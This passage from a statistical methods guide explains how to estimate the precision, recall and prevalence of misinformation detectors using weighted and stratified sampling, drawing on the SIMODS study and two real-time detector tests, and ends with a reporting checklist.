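
Every post in the frame needs a known chance of selection greater than zero. If that chance is π, a sampled post gets a weight of 1/π, because it stands for that many posts in the frame. The estimates are then

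precision = total weight of flagged false posts / total weight of flagged posts

recall = total weight of flagged false posts / total weight of false posts

Because the team chose the selection probabilities itself, these weights are more reliable than the importance weights described earlier, which a team usually has to estimate from data.

The people who label the posts should not see the detector's output. If they know it flagged a post, they may look harder for something wrong, which would make the detector seem more precise than it is. The team can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged posts in random order and hiding the scores.

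The team also needs a rule for posts that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Suppose that 300 of 500 flagged posts are false, 140 are true and 60 are misleading without containing a false statement. Precision is 0.60 if the misleading posts count as mistakes, 0.68 if the team leaves them out, and 0.72 if they count as correct flags. If the team chooses the rule after seeing these figures, it can choose the one that gives the result it prefers.

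### Counting posts or counting views

Researchers can count every post in a sample equally or in proportion to its views, and the choice can greatly change the measured performance. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 false posts in a week. Ten get 100,000 views each, and the other 990 get 100 each. A detector that catches nine of the popular posts and 300 of the others has a recall of 31% by posts and 85% by views.

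Weighting posts by views suits a platform that wants to limit exposure to misinformation, while counting them equally suits the German detector, whose target population includes each post once.

If the detector is already in use and the platform shows flagged posts to fewer people, the posts it correctly flags will get few views, and a view-weighted sample will contain mostly its failures. The team can avoid this by recording the detector's output during the test period without acting on it.

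It is safer to draw separate samples to estimate performance per view and performance per post. In principle, a view-weighted sample can provide both, because dividing each post's weight by its views makes all posts count equally. But a post with 100 views would then count 10,000 times as much as one with a million, so a handful of rarely viewed posts would largely determine the result.

### SIMODS

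SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project led by Science Feedback, has used view-weighted sampling. Its second wave collected about 3.3 million posts, mostly from October 2025, on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its own posts, and the researchers found most of the others by searching in the main languages of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Together, the posts had about 18 billion views.

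The researchers drew a view-weighted random sample from these, with 500 posts per platform and country and 12,000 in total. One professional fact-checker in each country labelled every post. A second fact-checker independently labelled 100 posts per platform, and the two discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label.

The project defines prevalence as the number of false or misleading posts divided by the total number of false or misleading, credible, and unverifiable posts. This leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. Including both groups raises TikTok's prevalence from 25% to 43%.

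Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers the first wave, from 17 March to 13 April 2025. The table gives the prevalence in both waves, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6%) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4%) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2%) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) |
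| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4%) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2%) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) |

The figures for X are identical in the two reports. Science Feedback takes the consistency of the two waves as confirmation that it is measuring structural features of the platforms. The agreement suggests that the method is repeatable, but any bias that both searches shared would also repeat. The largest increases were on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms where the researchers gained API access in time for the second wave, so the change in collection methods may explain part of the rise.

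These figures do not measure the share of misinformation on a whole platform, mainly because of the search terms. The terms covered five topics chosen partly for their high risk of misinformation: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Fact-checkers tested each term and dropped it if it did not lead to recent viral posts. For the ambiguous and misinformation-related terms, which made up half the list, they also dropped any term whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This second filter probably raises the measured prevalence.

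The sampling frame also varies between platforms. On Facebook, the downloadable data covered only Pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers, so smaller accounts were missing. LinkedIn's posts did not have to match a keyword, which may partly explain its low prevalence of misinformation.

### How much the keywords and labels matter

In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), members of the same project, measured some of this uncertainty by reanalysing the first wave. To imitate other possible keyword lists, they repeatedly drew terms at random from the existing list, so that some terms appeared several times and others not at all. They then resampled the posts retrieved with those terms and recalculated the prevalence.

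To account for labelling errors, they used the fifth of the sample that a senior fact-checker had also reviewed. They measured how often each of the junior fact-checkers' labels changed after review, then simulated changes at the same rates in the remaining posts. The table gives the results for the three platforms with keyword records. The first column differs slightly from the first-wave figures above, probably because it does not allow for labelling errors.

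| Platform | Sampling error only | Keyword choice added | Keyword choice and labelling added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.1% (17.9–22.6%) | 19.8% (12.6–25.5%) | 20.7% (14.8–26.9%) |
| YouTube | 6.8% (5.4–8.4%) | 6.8% (4.4–9.5%) | 8.2% (5.7–11.0%) |
| X | 8.7% (7.3–10.4%) | 9.1% (5.9–14.0%) | 9.3% (6.6–13.6%) |

Keyword choice made the intervals for TikTok and X more than two and a half times as wide. For French TikTok posts, the interval grew from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9%. Labelling errors mainly shifted the estimates rather than widening the intervals. On YouTube, correcting for them raised the estimated prevalence by about 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that the junior fact-checkers had missed some misinformation.

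The intervals for Facebook and Instagram hardly changed, but this does not show that their estimates are more robust, because the researchers had no keyword records for those platforms and so could not simulate a different list. Redrawing terms from an existing list also cannot reveal what the whole list missed.

TikTok's rise from 20% to 25% would fit inside an interval as wide as the one in the last column. If both waves used the same terms, part of the keyword error would cancel in the comparison, so the rise may still be real. But it is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

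SIMODS measures how common misinformation is and does not test any detector. A team could run its own detector on the labelled posts from the first wave, which Amarasinghe and colleagues have made public. But those posts date from early 2025, so a recent language model may have seen them or their fact-checks in training. The sample also contains very few false posts from some platforms. LinkedIn has at most 26, based on the 1.3% prevalence that Amarasinghe and colleagues found before correcting for labelling errors. If there were 25 and a detector caught 20, its true recall could be anywhere from 59% to 93%.

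### Estimating recall when false posts are rare

In a simple random sample, most labels go to true posts. If 2% of posts are false, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 false ones. A team can use its labels more efficiently by sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately, which is a form of stratified sampling.

Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of 100,000 posts. The team draws 500 posts at random from each group and labels them.

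| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the frame | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Posts labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each labelled post | 10 | 190 |
| False posts found | 300 | 5 |
| Estimated false posts in the frame | 3,000 | 950 |

The estimated precision is 300 / 500, or 0.60. The estimated recall is 3,000 / (3,000 + 950), or 0.76. Without the weights, the team would calculate a recall of 300 / 305, or 0.98, which is too high because it labelled one in ten of the flagged posts but only one in 190 of the others.

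The precision is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.64. The recall is less certain because it depends on five missed posts, each of which represents 190. The exact 95% interval for five in 500 is about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 310 to 2,200 missed posts. That uncertainty alone allows a recall from 0.58 to 0.91. With so few misses, the range also depends on the type of interval. The Wilson interval, which Amarasinghe and colleagues used for sampling error, gives 0.58 to 0.88.

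More labels would narrow the range, but slowly. If the team labelled another 4,500 unflagged posts, for a total of 5,000, and found 50 false ones among the 5,000, the range would narrow to 0.71–0.81.

The team can reduce the number of labels it needs by dividing the unflagged posts by score and labeling a larger share of those just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 posts fall in that band and contain 750 of the 950 misses. If the team takes 200 of its 500 labels from the band and 300 from the other 85,000 posts, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 420 to 300. Without dividing the posts, the team would need about twice as many labels to reach 300. It still needs to label some of the lowest-scoring posts, because a detector that has learned a shortcut can give misinformation a score far below the threshold.

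Labelling errors distort the estimate most among the unflagged posts. If fact-checkers wrongly labelled 1% of true posts false, they would report about five misses among 500 unflagged posts even if the detector had missed nothing. A second fact-checker should therefore review every unflagged post that the first labelled false, and a random share of the rest, since the first may have overlooked some false posts.

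### What happened in real-time tests

Researchers seldom test detectors on live content. Xiao and Mayer found that few papers on checking claims do so, even though the papers cite how slow manual fact-checking is as a reason to automate it. Among studies that rate whole websites, they found two with real-time tests and said that performance dropped significantly in both.

The first is the detector mentioned earlier that may have learned to recognise abandoned websites. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained it on about 550 sites each of disinformation, authentic news and other content. In cross-validation, its AUC for disinformation sites was 0.95 and its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.93.

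Hounsel and colleagues then ran the detector for five days on 1.3 million websites, which they found through new domain registrations, new security certificates and links on Twitter and Reddit. From the sites shared on Twitter, they drew 100 at random from each class the detector had assigned and labelled them by hand. Precision for disinformation was 0.05, so about five of the 100 sites flagged as disinformation were flagged correctly. With a sample this small, the true figure could be between about 2% and 11%. The researchers still considered the detector usable, since a person could quickly discard the false alarms, and it led them to two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

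They suggest three possible causes for the drop: the rarity of disinformation sites on the live web, the age of the training data, and artefacts such as the inactive sites. Rarity alone could explain it. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.05 if about 0.3% of sites were disinformation. The low precision therefore does not show that the detector's error rates had worsened.

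Measuring recall would have helped, but 100 labels per class are too few for that. Even if none of 100 sampled unflagged sites were disinformation, the true share among unflagged sites could be as high as 3.6%, or 12 times the share in this illustration.

The second test used a detector that classifies pages by their writing style and layout. Chen and Freire (2020), in *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*, trained it on about 14,000 pages from 137 sites. In cross-validation, it was 89% accurate and had an AUC of 0.97. They then spent 24 hours in October 2019 collecting tweets about the impeachment of Donald Trump, added earlier tweets by the same users, and extracted 4,042 websites from the links. Measured against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the detector had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.37.

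This drop is hard to interpret because Chen and Freire counted every flagged site without a rating as a mistake when they calculated "partial precision". Only 278 of the 890 newly discovered sites had ratings. Of the flagged sites with ratings, 76% were rated below "mostly factual", Chen and Freire's cutoff for fake news. The detector's actual precision was therefore probably higher than 0.24, and could be close to 0.76 if the unrated sites resembled the rated ones.

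Chen and Freire also checked the 20 unrated sites with the highest scores, and judged six low in factual quality and six mixed. Those 20 were the detector's most confident choices, so they cannot represent the rest. Chen and Freire could have got a usable estimate of precision by labelling a random sample of the unrated flagged sites. They also chose the detector's threshold using the same live data, which may slightly inflate its results.

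### What a published evaluation should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the results apply to another platform, period or group of users. The table lists what to include, with invented entries for the German-language detector.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Public German-language posts on X, Telegram and TikTok, text or video, each counted once |
| Frame and its gaps | All such posts on X and TikTok, and those in 14,000 listed Telegram channels; unlisted channels are missing |
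| Dates | Training data up to December 2026; test posts from 1–28 March 2027; labels from April 2027 |
| Detector | Model version, prompt, threshold and search settings, all fixed before the test |
| Sampling | Random draws within each platform, separately for flagged and unflagged posts, with the size of each group and the number drawn |
| Labels | Two fact-checkers who did not see the detector's output, their rate of agreement, and the rule for unverifiable posts |
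| Missing posts | The number drawn but not labelled, and the reasons |
| Overall results | Weighted precision, recall and false positive rate, and the estimated share of false posts |
| Results by group | The same figures for each platform, country and medium, with the number of true and false posts behind each |
| Intervals | 95% intervals that allow for several posts from one account or about one event, and a list of the uncertainties they leave out, such as the choice of keywords |
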